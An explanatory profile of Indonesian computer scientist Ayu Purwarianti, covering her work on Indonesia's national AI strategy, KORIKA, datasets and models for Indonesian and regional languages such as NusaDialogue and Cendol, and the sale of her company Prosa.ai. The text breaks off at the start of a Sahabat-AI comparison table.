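# Ayu Purwarianti on Indonesian AI strategy and responsible AI

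## Her career and her part in Indonesia's national AI strategy

Ayu Purwarianti is an Indonesian computer scientist at Institut Teknologi Bandung (ITB), a public technical university in West Java. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that enables machines to handle human language, and much of her work concerns the Indonesian language. She co-founded the language-technology company Prosa.ai. She is one of 80 authors listed in the 2020 Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial (Stranas KA), Indonesia's national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045. In 2025 she was vice chair of KORIKA, an association that brings government, universities, companies and communities together on AI research and industrial innovation. She also gives public talks on human-centred AI, which serves human well-being and stays under human control.

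### From question answering to language models

She earned her first degree at ITB in 1999 and her master's there in 2002, according to her ITB staff profile, *Dr. Eng. Ayu Purwarianti, S.T, M.T*. She received her doctorate from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan in December 2007.

Underline's *Ayu Purwarianti*, a biography on a site for conference recordings, gives the full title of her dissertation, which was about question answering. A question answering system takes a question in ordinary words and returns an answer rather than a list of documents, as a search engine would. Purwarianti worked on three versions. In one, the question and documents were both in Indonesian. In the other two, the question was in Indonesian but the answer had to be found in English or Japanese text, so the system also had to work across two languages. This is useful to people whose language has little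 digital text, since the answer they want may exist only in another language.

Profiles of her disagree about when she began teaching. CompassList's *Ayu Purwarianti* has her lecturing at ITB from 2001, a year before her master's, while Underline's profile has her starting after her doctorate. Both could be right if she went to Japan on leave from a junior post. She is now a *lektor kepala*, equivalent to an associate professor. *Ayu Purwarianti*, an undated profile from the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, credits her with more than 100 papers and with heading ITB's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and informatics.

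She chaired the Indonesian Association for Computational Linguistics from 2016 to 2018 and the education chapter of the Indonesian section of IEEE, the international engineers' body, from 2017 to 2019. In August 2019 she took over ITB's Artificial Intelligence Center, and she was running it when the national strategy came out. She seems to have handed it over since then, because in the slides for her August 2025 talk, *AI For Humanity*, she listed her posts as ITB lecturer, researcher at the AI Center, vice chair of KORIKA and advisor to the Indonesia AI Institute.

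The projects on her ITB profile reflect how the field changed in those years. They include a plagiarism detector for Indonesian and English papers (2014) and software for taking meeting minutes (2016), which combined speech recognition, machine translation and automatic summarising. In 2020 and 2021 there were several projects on detecting hoaxes and one that monitored complaints about Covid-19 on social media. By 2022 the projects included work on pretrained language models for the languages of Indonesia, and by 2024 a large language model for monitoring social media. The entries for 2026 include a chatbot that screens people for mental health conditions. The profile also lists projects outside language processing, including one from 2022 that applied AI to fish farming and one from 2023 that searched galaxy surveys for gravitational lenses.

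A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write text and answer questions. Purwarianti illustrates this in her 2025 slides with a national slogan. The model produces "Indonesia", then "Emas" (golden), then "2045", adding each word to its input before predicting the next. Golden Indonesia 2045 is the government's programme to make Indonesia a developed country by the centenary of its independence. The national AI strategy is designed to end in the same year.

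### Drafting Stranas KA

BPPT, the state technology agency then headed by Hammam Riza, convened the drafting. Hammam later became president of KORIKA. *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia* (2020) describes itself as the outcome of discussions among experts from government, universities, industry and "communities", which here mostly means professional and AI associations. Indonesian policy documents call this arrangement the quadruple helix. Hammam and the research minister, Bambang Brodjonegoro, dated their forewords July 2020, and the minister promised a public consultation. BPPT's press printed the book that December.

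Five working groups did the writing. Four of them matched the strategy's four focus areas: ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and research and industrial innovation. The fifth group dealt with priorities and quick wins. The priority fields, where the government wanted to see AI at work first, also number five:

- health services
- bureaucratic reform
- education and research
- food security
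- mobility and smart cities

Language technology is not among them. The drafters discuss it earlier, in their analysis of national strengths and weaknesses. They count Indonesian and the regional languages as a valuable asset for training data, and the shortage of open collections of Indonesian text and speech as a weakness. The targets were for AI to raise GDP by 10.5 percent by 2030 and 22.5 percent by 2045, and for Indonesia to rank among the world's top ten in mastery of the technology by 2030.

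BPPT defined the strategy as a national policy direction, a reference for ministries, agencies, local governments and others, but it was not law. It would bind them only if the president adopted it as a presidential regulation. The drafters put that step in the medium-term plan because such a regulation can take more than a year to write. In an undated GovInsider interview, *How Indonesia’s new national strategy aims to accelerate the growth*, Hammam said that his team had produced a draft regulation in 2021 and that it was awaiting the president's signature. At the end of November 2023, the deputy communications minister still described the regulation as yet to come.

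In the roadmap for 2025 to 2045, BPPT is the executing agency for AI in energy, supply chains, finance and defence, among other sectors. The research agency BRIN has since absorbed BPPT.

Purwarianti contributed to the strategy's work on talent. The author list appears to place her second of 18 in the talent group, after its chair, Mirna Adriani of Universitas Indonesia, with ITB as her affiliation. This reading depends on the order of the headings and names, but the groups' membership supports it. The ethics and policy group has lawyers, a communications ministry official and two people from the national cyber agency. The people listed around Purwarianti are mainly university computer scientists, along with people from the AI companies Kata.ai and Nodeflux, the online marketplace Bukalapak, Telkom, the financial regulator and the president's staff office.

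It is unclear how much her second place means, since BPPT assigned roles only to the groups' chairs. She is not among the strategy's reviewers or editors. It is fair to call her a co-author of the strategy through its talent group, but calling her its architect or crediting her with its chapter on ethics would go well beyond the evidence.

### The talent chapter

In Chapter 4, the drafters wrote that Indonesia could not keep up with the demand for AI talent in either number or quality, and they blamed a poor fit between what education supplied and what industry wanted. In their analysis of strengths and weaknesses, they added that Indonesia had few lecturers and professors in AI, that most universities lacked the laboratories, datasets or syllabuses to teach it, and that able people were leaving for better pay abroad or with foreign firms. The chapter has no figure for the size of the gap,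 and its first proposals are for studies to measure it.

The group wanted three kinds of people: workers who develop products, researchers who invent new ones, and entrepreneurs who start new industries. Purwarianti, by then a lecturer, researcher and company co-founder, had some experience of all three kinds of work. The group's main instrument was certification, to be developed in stages. Ministries would first survey what industry needed and how many workers, researchers and entrepreneurs the country had, including Indonesians abroad. They would then use the surveys to draw up an occupational map, a classification of AI jobs tied to the nine levels of the national qualifications framework. The map would lead to national competence standards, and licensed bodies would test people against them.

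A certificate can help an employer who cannot judge a degree in AI, but standards in this field age quickly. The drafters knew this and asked for periodic renewal, but LLM-based chatbots reached the general public only two years after the strategy was published, and a standard written in 2020 would have offered little guidance on them.

In a second programme, on what they called talent management, the drafters proposed a single national database of AI talent, which would be used to steer people towards suitable employers, and a plan with a budget for scholarships. Schools would teach computational thinking, the habit of breaking a problem down so that a computer can help solve it, from the primary years on. The drafters also wanted the certification scheme to include national character and nationalism, and suggested that the agency in charge of Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian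 state, take the lead on this. They did not explain how engineers would be examined on these subjects.

For teaching, the chapter proposes shared course materials, computing equipment, case studies guided by companies, and training data from several media for students to practise on. The training data proposal is the closest to Purwarianti's own research. The chapter also proposes incentives for AI researchers and for companies that work with universities.

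The most ambitious idea was a new national enterprise "of multinational scale". Government and industry would found it and arrange its funding. Indonesians with experience in multinational companies would direct it, and its staff of 100 would come from a nationwide selection. It would begin with market research, product research and product development, and its earnings would then provide universities with data, funds and facilities. Over time the universities would take over the research and product work while the enterprise kept a management role, and its entrepreneurial staff would leave to found start-ups. The plan depends on first building an enterprise that earns enough to support its partners, and the chapter does not estimate what that would cost.

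The drafters named a lead ministry and its helpers for nearly every activity, usually writing that the work *dapat dilakukan* ("can be done") by that ministry. This wording made the assignments suggestions, consistent with the document's non-binding status. The drafting group had 18 members, and editors and reviewers worked on the text after them. BPPT did not attribute any passage to Purwarianti.

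### KORIKA

Several of the working groups asked for an organisation to coordinate this work. The group on research and industrial innovation named it Kolaborasi Riset dan Inovasi Industri Kecerdasan Artifisial (KORI-KA) and wanted it both to set priorities and supervise the programmes, and to run them from day to day as a programme office. In chapter 8, the drafters added that the organisation should depend as little as possible on the state budget, recruit openly, pay private-sector salaries and avoid monopolies and political interests. It should have a fixed term, for example three years, and continue only after an evaluation. It mainly needed the government to give it legitimacy.

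The resulting association, KORIKA, dropped the hyphen from its name. Hammam told GovInsider that the strategy had mandated KORIKA's formation and that anyone could join, including individuals, public bodies and companies. It was active by June 2022, when it supported an AI and automation trade show in Jakarta, which The Jakarta Post covered in *World AI & RPA Show highlights role of AI in Indonesian development* (2022).

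KORIKA is closely connected to the drafting of the strategy. Hammam headed BPPT from 2019 to 2021 and then led KORIKA, according to his WAN-IFRA profile, *Prof. Dr. Hammam Riza*. The strategy's secretariat was on the 18th floor of BPPT's building on Jalan Thamrin in Jakarta. Nur Anis Hadiyati, the association's director of AI governance and ethics, gave the same floor as KORIKA's office in *AI for Climate Action in Indonesia* (2026).

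KORIKA made its best-known announcement on Wednesday 14 June 2023 (Nur, *KORIKA, Open AI to develop an AI with Indonesian values*). At an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Hammam said that KORIKA and OpenAI would build an AI system in keeping with the Indonesian way of life. People would take part at every stage of development, an approach he called human-in-the-loop. ANTARA (2023) reported his view that this would prevent biased data and make the system explainable. Human involvement guarantees neither, because the people who select and label data have their own biases, and a model can stay opaque however many people helped to build it. Hammam gave ANTARA no budget, date or product, and the news agency did not quote Purwarianti.

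The association's most direct policy work was a revision of the strategy itself. On 30 November 2023, at the launch of a project to build an Indonesian LLM, Hammam said that the communications ministry (then Kominfo, now Komdigi) had told KORIKA to revise Stranas KA at once because of generative AI, which produces text and images. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, agreed that the 2020 text did not cover the developments of the previous two years, and said an update should address bias, discrimination and hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false statements. Hammam wanted to finish before the February 2024 general election so that work under the new version could start that year. Otherwise "we will be late again", he said in VOI's *CORIKA Targets Revision Of Artificial Intelligence Stranas Can Be Completed Before Election*.

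No finished revision of Stranas KA has been found. KORIKA still described its mission by reference to the strategy in December 2024, when InfoKomputer reported that Hammam would lead a delegation to Russia for the founding of an AI alliance of the BRICS+ countries. By February 2026, Hadiyati's list under "national strategic direction" included the national development plan for 2025 to 2029 and an AI roadmap for the same years, but not Stranas KA. She did not write that the roadmap had replaced the strategy, and her list is marked "subject to update". Still, Stranas KA is probably no longer the working document, since a director of the body created under it left it out. Hadiyati also listed the step from strategy to operations among the remaining gaps.

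It is hard to tell what Purwarianti herself did at KORIKA. Hammam announced the OpenAI partnership and the revision. He also spoke at the launch of the association's chatbot, according to VOI's *Korika Launches Korika Chat, Local GenAI Plantform For Access To Public Information* (September 2025). Sri Safitri, who is also listed in the strategy's talent group, negotiated the alliance declaration in Russia for Indonesia. Purwarianti may have done a great deal as vice chair that was not reported, but no public evidence ties her to any of these decisions or shows that Hammam's statements represent her views. Her August 2025 slides are the latest evidence that she held the post. KORIKA was still active the following February, but it is not clear whether she was still vice chair.

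## Her case for collecting data in Indonesia's languages

Purwarianti's data projects are based on her account of the two ways to build NLP software, which Permana reports in *An ITB Lecturer Makes Development on Natural Language Processing*, an undated university profile. In a rule-based system, people write every rule by hand, while in a machine-learning system they supply training data and the program finds patterns that it can apply to words that were not in the data. She said that most of her own systems used machine learning, and that the abundance of data on the internet was one reason NLP had advanced so fast.

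Her case for collecting data starts with the lack of abundant online text in most of Indonesia's languages. A model serves people only in the languages it has learned from, so when text isn't available online, someone has to write, record or translate it. Someone also has to build tests, because without them nobody could check a company's claim that its product works in Buginese. This argument is a reconstruction from her interviews and from the projects she has joined since 2020, nearly all of which had many co-authors.

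### Why the regional languages are hard

Indonesia has more than 700 regional languages in addition to its national language, Indonesian. Nearly all of them are low-resource, meaning there is little digital text or speech for a model to learn from. Aji, Winata and colleagues (2022) measured the shortage in *One Country, 700+ Languages*. Purwarianti was not an author, though several of them also worked with her on the datasets described below. Javanese, the largest regional language, has roughly as many speakers as Italian, but in 2021 Wikipedia held more than 3 gigabytes of articles in Italian and less than 50 megabytes in Javanese. In mC4, a huge collection of web text for training multilingual models, about one token (a word or piece of a word) in ten million was Javanese. Most of the other regional languages have no Wikipedia, and people mainly speak them rather than write them.

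A single language can also vary a great deal. In the province of Jambi on Sumatra, the Jambi Malay word for "I" may be *sayo*, *aku* or *ambo*, depending on the village. Javanese varies both by region and by politeness, with different words in Ngoko, the everyday style, and Krama, the polite one. Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to translate 29 simple sentences into several varieties of Javanese and ran the results through programs that identify languages. The best of these programs recognised 83 percent of the Ngoko sentences from central Java but only 55 percent of those from the east. The test was small, but such errors are serious because developers use these programs to gather training text from the web. A dialect that the program misses is left out of the training data, and the next model handles it worse.

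Many of the languages have no spelling standard that people know and use. Speakers of eastern Javanese write "there is" as *ana*, *ono* or *onok*, and a program that treats each spelling as a separate word counts three rare words instead of one common one. Indonesians also mix languages within a sentence and even within a word. *Quotenya*, from social media, joins the English "quote" to an Indonesian ending that means "his" or "her".

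Aji and colleagues wanted data collection to begin as soon as possible, which supports Purwarianti's case. They also wanted more work on speech and the development of methods that need less data. They doubted that language technology was relevant where people do not see the internet as a basic need.

### From Indonesian to the regional languages

The first of the large shared projects, *IndoNLU* (Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues, 2020), dealt only with Indonesian, the national language. Purwarianti was the last-named author. The

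paper introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, with twelve tasks, including recognising emotions in tweets, labelling parts of speech and finding the answer to a question in a news passage. She had co-authored the source datasets for six of the tasks, among them a question answering set from 2007. The team also compiled Indo4B, about four billion words of text, and trained a model called IndoBERT on it.

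The team tested the models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The largest IndoBERT averaged 88.4 out of 100 on the classification tasks, against 88.3 for XLM-R, a multilingual model with more than one and a half times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On tasks that involve labelling words within a text, XLM-R led by 81.9 to 81.3. Wilie and colleagues described IndoBERT's lead in classification as large, which is true against the weaker multilingual models but not against the best one. A side experiment better supports careful data collection. The team compared word representations trained on Indo4B (23 gigabytes) with a set trained on a web crawl that they estimated at 180 gigabytes. The Indo4B set gave better results on nine of the twelve tasks, though usually by modest margins.

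*IndoNLG* (2021), which Purwarianti also co-authored, extended the work to text generation and added Javanese and Sundanese. It produced two models, IndoBART and IndoGPT, which the NusaDialogue team later used.

By then a good deal of Indonesian data existed, but much of it was scattered, undocumented or private. *NusaCrowd* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2022), which again lists Purwarianti last, catalogues 137 datasets and provides standard programs for loading 118 of them. The owners kept control of their data, and the team persuaded some to open 14 previously closed datasets to the public. The catalogue covers Indonesian and 18 other languages, but about three quarters of the datasets are Indonesian text.

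The team used the catalogue to test multilingual models of the time zero-shot, meaning without worked examples. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. BLOOMZ scored between 5 and 8 when translating between English and Indonesian and between 2 and 3 between Indonesian and the regional languages, both too low to be usable.

The speech results were more encouraging. The best speech recogniser the team fine-tuned on Buginese recordings alone had a word error rate of 90 percent. Fine-tuning on 17 datasets in eight languages together reduced the rate to 42 percent for Buginese, and from 24 to 17 percent for Minangkabau. Recordings in one language evidently help with recognising another, so the datasets are more useful combined than used separately.

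In 2024, Purwarianti and her co-authors moved from gathering data to building LLMs. They built Cendol, a family of open models trained to follow instructions in Indonesian and 18 regional languages. Other developers can build on these models, and *Lius* (2026) describes a translation system for Kupang Malay that starts from three of the smaller ones. In an outside test, *LORAXBENCH*, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave a larger Cendol model a set of tasks in everyday Javanese. It scored 34 percent on a reasoning task with three possible answers and 50 percent on one with two, about what guessing would produce. It did better, at 65 percent, when the answer was in a passage supplied with the question. Cendol's developers had built this version on Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, so its weakness may be due more to that starting point than to the Indonesian data.

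### NusaDialogue

The fullest example of Purwarianti's approach is *NusaDialogue* (Purwarianti, Adhista and colleagues, 2025), a collection of conversations in Balinese, Buginese and Minangkabau. She and her colleagues objected that most datasets in such languages were translations, which tend to carry over the wording and subject matter of the original. They wanted native speakers to write about their own lives in everyday language. Prosa.ai, the company she co-founded, did much of the work, with funding from the German development agency GIZ.

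Recruiting writers was hard. Of 462 applicants, 118 passed a test that involved translating Indonesian sentences and writing a paragraph in their own language, and only 73 stayed to the end. The team gave them 17 topics, from food and hobbies to history and politics, divided into 185 subtopics. For each item, a writer composed a dialogue of about 200 words between two people and a paragraph of about 100 words with the same content. To get a varied vocabulary, the team required the paragraph to be a description, a narrative, an explanation, an argument or an attempt to persuade.

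The team reviewed the writers' work with them every two weeks. A program flagged pairs of texts that were too similar, and the writers revised them. Other speakers then checked that each dialogue fitted its topic, that the paragraph matched the dialogue and that the writing was correct. Less than 10 percent of the data in each language needed revision. The more serious faults were duplication and texts that were still mostly in Indonesian, a sign that bilingual writers readily slip into the national language.

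The target was 10,000 pairs and 3 million words for each language. The writers produced between 10,255 and 10,355 pairs and about 3.7 million words in each, for a total of nearly 31,000 pairs and 11 million words. If the 73 people who finished wrote nearly all of it, each produced more than 400 pairs, or about 150,000 words. Repeating this for hundreds of languages would take enormous effort, and many of them have far fewer speakers to recruit from.

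The team then tested how well models could summarise the dialogues. They fine-tuned three models on about 8,000 pairs in each language and prompted other models with an instruction and either zero or two examples. The scores below are for ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the human summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect match scores 100.

| Model and setting | Minangkabau | Balinese | Buginese |
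|---|---|---|---|
| IndoBART, fine-tuned | 45.3 | 34.4 | 41.9 |
| mT5-large, fine-tuned | 21.5 | 21.1 | 28.4 |
| IndoGPT, fine-tuned | 12.3 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 14.5 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 (13B), no examples | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (13B), two examples | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Purwarianti and colleagues concluded that LLMs could not summarise dialogue in these languages. IndoBART's lead shows how much a few thousand good examples can help a small model, but the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of texts by the same group of writers. The scores without examples are also weak evidence about understanding, because none of the team's three instructions, two in Indonesian and one in English, named the language of the reply. A model that understood a Balinese dialogue perfectly but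 summarised it in Indonesian would have scored badly. Adding two examples, which make the desired language plain, raised GPT-3.5's Balinese score from 12.0 to 21.5.

Another experiment is relevant to whether every language needs its own data. The team fine-tuned each model on two of the languages and tested it on the one left out. IndoGPT's scores collapsed to between 2.8 and 3.8, and mT5-large lost between 3 and 9 points. IndoBART lost only 3 points in Minangkabau and 5 in Buginese, and it gained almost 3 in Balinese. (Its Balinese and Buginese scores are identical at 36.97, so one may be a copying error.) The team stressed the losses, especially in Buginese, and took them as a sign that learning transfers poorly between these languages. IndoBART's results suggest that, with the right model, data in one regional language can largely replace data in another.

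### Who uses the data

In The Sociable's *Preserving Indonesia’s native languages with an AI dataset, blueprint for future projects* (August 2026), Purwarianti said that the aim of NusaDialogue had been to encourage researchers to gather language data in their own regions, but "we have not quite accomplished that". By then a larger company had bought Prosa.ai. NusaDialogue was still public, but the article reported 56 downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and 20 for a companion dataset of translations.

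Those figures may understate the use. The Hugging Face counter on the page for the companion dataset, *NusaTranslation*, shows only the last month's downloads, so 56 and 20 may be monthly figures rather than totals. They also exclude copies from other sites. However, people must log in and share their contact details to get NusaTranslation, which probably deters some of them.

Downloads are a poor measure in any case, because one research team can put a dataset to wide use. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of text for training models on roughly the kind of language children encounter, uses NusaDialogue for Indonesia's regional languages in preference to Wikipedia. Elsewhere in the country, native speakers with linguistic training put together Mozilla Data Collective's *Manggarai Language for NLP*, which contains five hours of speech in a language of western Flores. Nothing connects that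 project to NusaDialogue, so it does not contradict Purwarianti's admission.

Low use could also mean that dialogue was not what people most wanted. Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, analysed answers from 811 speakers of 70 languages, who rated six technologies for their regional language. On a scale from 0 to 1, information search came first at 0.86 and translation second at 0.77. Digital assistants, the technology that dialogue data would best support, came last at 0.66. That is still about what they would have scored if everyone had chosen "important", and speakers of endangered languages rated them higher than the rest did. The team recruited through professional networks and nearly all the respondents regularly used a computer or phone, so the survey is weak evidence about people who are offline. Still, it suggests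 that NusaTranslation, with about 140,000 translated passages in each of its three languages, is closer to what people want than the better-known dialogues.

### Newer models and the remaining gap

The newest models in the NusaDialogue tests date from 2023, and general models have improved a great deal since. The gap has largely closed for Indonesian translation. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 55.3 BLEU from English into Indonesian, compared with 56.8 into Latin American Spanish and 46.6 into French. BLEU scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but Indonesian is plainly among the well-served ones. This weakens the case for collecting more general Indonesian text for translation.

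The broadest evidence on the regional languages comes from LoraxBench, the benchmark that Aji and Cohn used to test Cendol. Aji had also worked on NusaDialogue. Professional translators, all native speakers, translated Indonesian test questions into 19 regional languages, and other native speakers checked the translations. The six tasks range from translation to questions about culture. Aji and Cohn found that models generally did worse in the regional languages than in Indonesian, and that Buginese was consistently among the hard ones. A language's number of speakers did not reliably predict how well models did in it. Models did well in Musi and Banjar, which have fewer speakers than several of the harder languages and have received less research attention.

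Models made for Indonesia or Southeast Asia had no clear lead over general ones. For example, on a cause-and-effect task in everyday Javanese, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 72 percent right. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian adaptation of the same model, got 80 percent, so local training helped. But Gemma 3, a newer and somewhat larger general model, also got 80 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92 percent.

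These results cast doubt on the need for a separate Indonesian effort to train models on local-language text, at least for a language as large as Javanese. They do not refute the idea that a model must learn a language from somewhere, because the general models also learned their Javanese from text, which may have included public datasets.

There is less evidence from 2026 on the smaller languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) includes two short examples with Claude Opus 4.6. When asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, the model answered "No", but it then translated an Acehnese sentence as "Today is Nin's first day of school". It gave the same answer about Buginese and again produced a translation. Single sentences can't show how good a model is, but these show that its answers about which languages it can use are unreliable, so its abilities have to be tested.

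Writing is probably harder for the models than reading. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) compares ways of getting current models to write Minangkabau. With a plain instruction and reasoning mode on, the off-target rate, apparently the share of output not in the intended language, was 0.28 for Claude, 0.31 for GPT and 0.22 for Gemini. Human-selected vocabularies cut it to 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. Aji and Cohn had found that adding dictionary entries to the prompt made their models perform worse, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how the words are chosen. The Minangkabau result supports a more modest version of Purwarianti's case, in which a small amount of material from native speakers still improves the strongest general models.

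The need for test data has held up better than the need for training data. In October 2026, *DeepSEA* introduced another human-translated benchmark, for 12 Southeast Asian languages, because existing ones concentrated on national languages such as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai. Having an LLM mark the answers would be cheaper. Aji and Cohn tried this with Gemini and got results similar to those from their stricter answer matching, but questioned whether an LLM could judge reliably in languages with so little data.

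## Her case for Indonesian models and companies

In 2023, Purwarianti co-signed *ChatGPT for Bahasa Indonesia*, a post announcing that three companies were developing an Indonesian alternative to ChatGPT, an LLM for the country's businesses. The companies were her own Prosa.ai; Datasaur, which makes tools for labelling training data; and GLAIR (GDP Labs AI Research). Hammam Riza of KORIKA and On Lee, chief technology officer of the venture capital firm GDP Venture, also signed the post. It is undated, but the team compared its chatbot with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

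### The argument for an Indonesian ChatGPT

The five signatories found three faults with ChatGPT. First, OpenAI had trained it on far less Indonesian than English. The signatories cited a January 2023 count in which 58.8 percent of websites were in English and 0.6 percent in Indonesian. Second, it lacked local knowledge, so it would recognise Coca-Cola but perhaps not the Indonesian brand Limun Linggardjati. Third, its training data ended in 2021, so it could not answer questions about current weather or share prices.

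The outdated data affected English speakers just as much, and web search has since largely solved the problem. The other two complaints were specific to Indonesia, though a count of websites is only a rough guide to what a model has learned.

The team presented two questions to show that their chatbot did better than GPT-4. When asked what employment is, the chatbot gave the definition in a government document on Indonesia's Omnibus Law and cited the document. When asked for the daily limit on transfers between banks, it answered from the website of one bank, BCA, whose information the team had put in the training data. They faulted GPT-4 for giving general answers without sources. But the bank question did not mention BCA, so GPT-4 had no basis for giving BCA's limit. It might have done as well if given the same documents. The examples are a good argument for connecting a chatbot to Indonesian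 documents, but weak evidence that the model itself has to be Indonesian.

The team did not disclose the model's size or what they had built it on. They described harnessing an LLM and tailoring it to Indonesian, so they had probably adapted an existing one. They planned to add local dialects and everyday slang, and to improve how it handled scanned documents and tables.

### What became of the project

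A larger partnership followed on 30 November 2023, when GLAIR, Datasaur, KORIKA and the state research agency BRIN signed an agreement with AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme. Prosa.ai did not sign it, and press reports do not mention Purwarianti. The two projects were still closely related. DailySocial's *Indonesian "Large Language Model" Project Announced* gives the same website figures as the earlier post, and On Lee spoke for GDP Venture, which had invested in both GLAIR and Datasaur.

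The plan was to adapt SEA-LION, AI Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and make the result open to anyone. William Tjhi of AI Singapore said his team needed Indonesian partners because only local experts could tell what was sensitive in their country (Juwita, 2023, *Singaporean researchers to help create Indonesian language-based AI*). On Lee told DailySocial that it was hard to compete head-on with a general-purpose product like ChatGPT, and that the partners wanted something more specialised.

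They signed only a letter of intent, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore, Indonesia to co-develop Bahasa Indonesia ChatGPT-like tool*. There is no sign that the partners released a model under it, or that the three companies released the one Purwarianti had announced. In September 2025, KORIKA and Datasaur launched Korika Chat, a chatbot that searches documents and public information for state companies, public institutions and small businesses. GLAIR now sells *GLChat*, a chatbot platform that companies connect to their own data. Both products are more like the two demonstrations of 2023 than a national language model.

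AI Singapore did help produce an Indonesian LLM, but with other Indonesian partners. In November 2024, a year after the letter of intent, the technology company GoTo and the mobile operator Indosat launched Sahabat-AI ("close friend"). NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*, a technical description of one of the first models, lists Tjhi and Darius Liu on the development team. Both had spoken for AI Singapore at the 2023 signing. ITB is one of the project's academic partners, but Purwarianti is not on the team.

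### The rise and sale of Prosa.ai

Purwarianti founded Prosa.ai in 2018 with Dessi Puji Lestari and Teguh Eko Budiarto, who became its chief executive. The company grew out of the founders' research, according to DailySocial's *Prosa.ai Receives Series A Funding from GDP Venture*. Kaskus, a company in GDP Venture's portfolio, provided its first funding. In June 2019, GDP Venture led a second round of undisclosed size, and On Lee sat on Prosa.ai's board.

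Prosa.ai and the communications ministry, an early partner, launched a chatbot in 2019 that checked news articles and links for hoaxes, first on the messaging service Telegram, as described in CompassList's *Prosa.ai and Indonesian ministry fight fake news with anti-hoax chatbot*. Most of the company's revenue, however, came from an interface that let other businesses add its text analysis to their own software, Budiarto told Li around the end of 2021 in *Prosa.ai trains systems to process human speech in Bahasa Indonesia*. He described call centres with piles of recordings that they did not know how to use. Prosa.ai also sold voice recognition for checking customers' identities, and had begun selling individuals software that reads text aloud, with prices starting at 50,000 rupiah (about $3.50) a month. Its later products included Meemo, which transcribes meetings, and Conversa, for customer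 service chatbots.

Budiarto said that business volume had grown by half in a year, that he expected a profit soon, and that the company planned to raise a third round of funding by the middle of 2022. There is no public record that the round closed. He also said that the company's own benchmark study had found its software the most accurate for Indonesian, ahead of local and global competitors, but Li gave no figures from the study.

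In May 2026, at the closing ceremony of the German programme that had funded NusaDialogue, Purwarianti told programme adviser Karlina Octaviany that a larger company had bought Prosa.ai, which would close. In August she confirmed to The Sociable that the buyer was GLAIR, which belongs to the Indonesian conglomerate Djarum, and that GLAIR now owned all of Prosa.ai's resources. Some employees stayed and others left. She said most of the former staff were doing fairly well because their skills were still rare.

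GLAIR already had ties to Prosa.ai. On Lee, who had sat on Prosa.ai's board, was also chief executive of GDP Labs, and the two companies had worked together on the 2023 chatbot. Prosa.ai therefore became part of the business group that had financed it since its first year. Neither side has published a price, so it is unclear whether the founders and investors made or lost money.

### Why she thinks local companies struggle

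Purwarianti gave The Sociable three reasons why companies like hers struggle. Large foreign companies such as Google offer more complete packages, with speech recognition as one feature among many, and Prosa.ai's packages could not match them. Indonesian buyers have little enthusiasm for locally made products. The state treats a start-up "just like any other company", which is hard for one without much capital. According to the article, foreign companies also often give away services that local ones have to charge for, and tax relief and public funding are not enough to keep a start-up's servers running.

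She knows the business from the inside, but she is also explaining the end of a company she co-founded, and all three reasons place the cause outside it. She did not discuss its prices, management or product quality, or the wider market. According to Gordon (2026), in *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*, investors once keen on Indonesian technology companies lost their optimism, so a company that planned to raise money in 2022 may simply have been unlucky with its timing.

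Indosat provides good evidence for her point about foreign packages. It promotes Sahabat-AI as Indonesia's own AI, but it also offers Google's Gemini to its mobile customers. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told analysts that he expected this kind of deal to raise revenue per user. A start-up that sells transcription by subscription therefore has to compete with any AI services included in its customers' phone plans.

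The evidence on domestic demand is more mixed. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, has published a case study of Rafiqspace.ai, an Indonesian company that sells speech transcription to government agencies and health institutions. The national parliament and Jakarta's city council need verbatim records of their sessions, and typing up an hour of audio by hand took three to four hours. So an Indonesian transcription product does have Indonesian buyers, at least in government. But NVIDIA wrote the study to promote its own technology, and its claim that no commercial tool was a workable alternative is odd, since Prosa.ai had a meeting transcription product. Either the product did not suit these customers or Prosa.ai failed to sell it to them.

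### Sahabat-AI and locally hosted models

The companies behind Sahabat-AI make a different case, based on AI sovereignty, which is a country's ability to build, run and govern AI without depending on foreign companies. Lim (2025) reported in *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’* that when they launched a 70-billion-parameter version in June 2025, Indosat stressed that all the data and processors used to serve it were in Indonesia or on users' own servers. GoTo's chief executive at the time, Patrick Walujo, linked the model to President Prabowo's vision of "locally developed, locally hosted technology". Sinha also made a cultural argument, telling The Information that a model from the United States or China would certainly be biased and that countries that did not develop their own AI would become mere "consumption markets".

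"Locally hosted" is accurate, but "locally developed" is only partly so. The Sahabat-AI model that NVIDIA describes is an adaptation of Google's Gemma 2. Of the 38 people on its development team, 28 worked for AI Singapore and 10 for GoTo. The team trained it further on Indonesian text, then on about 448,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese and 98,000 in Sundanese, with some in English. They compared it with the original Gemma 2 on a set of language tasks scored out of 100:

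| Language | Gemma 2 (9B) | Sahabat-AI (9B) | Sahabat-AI (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
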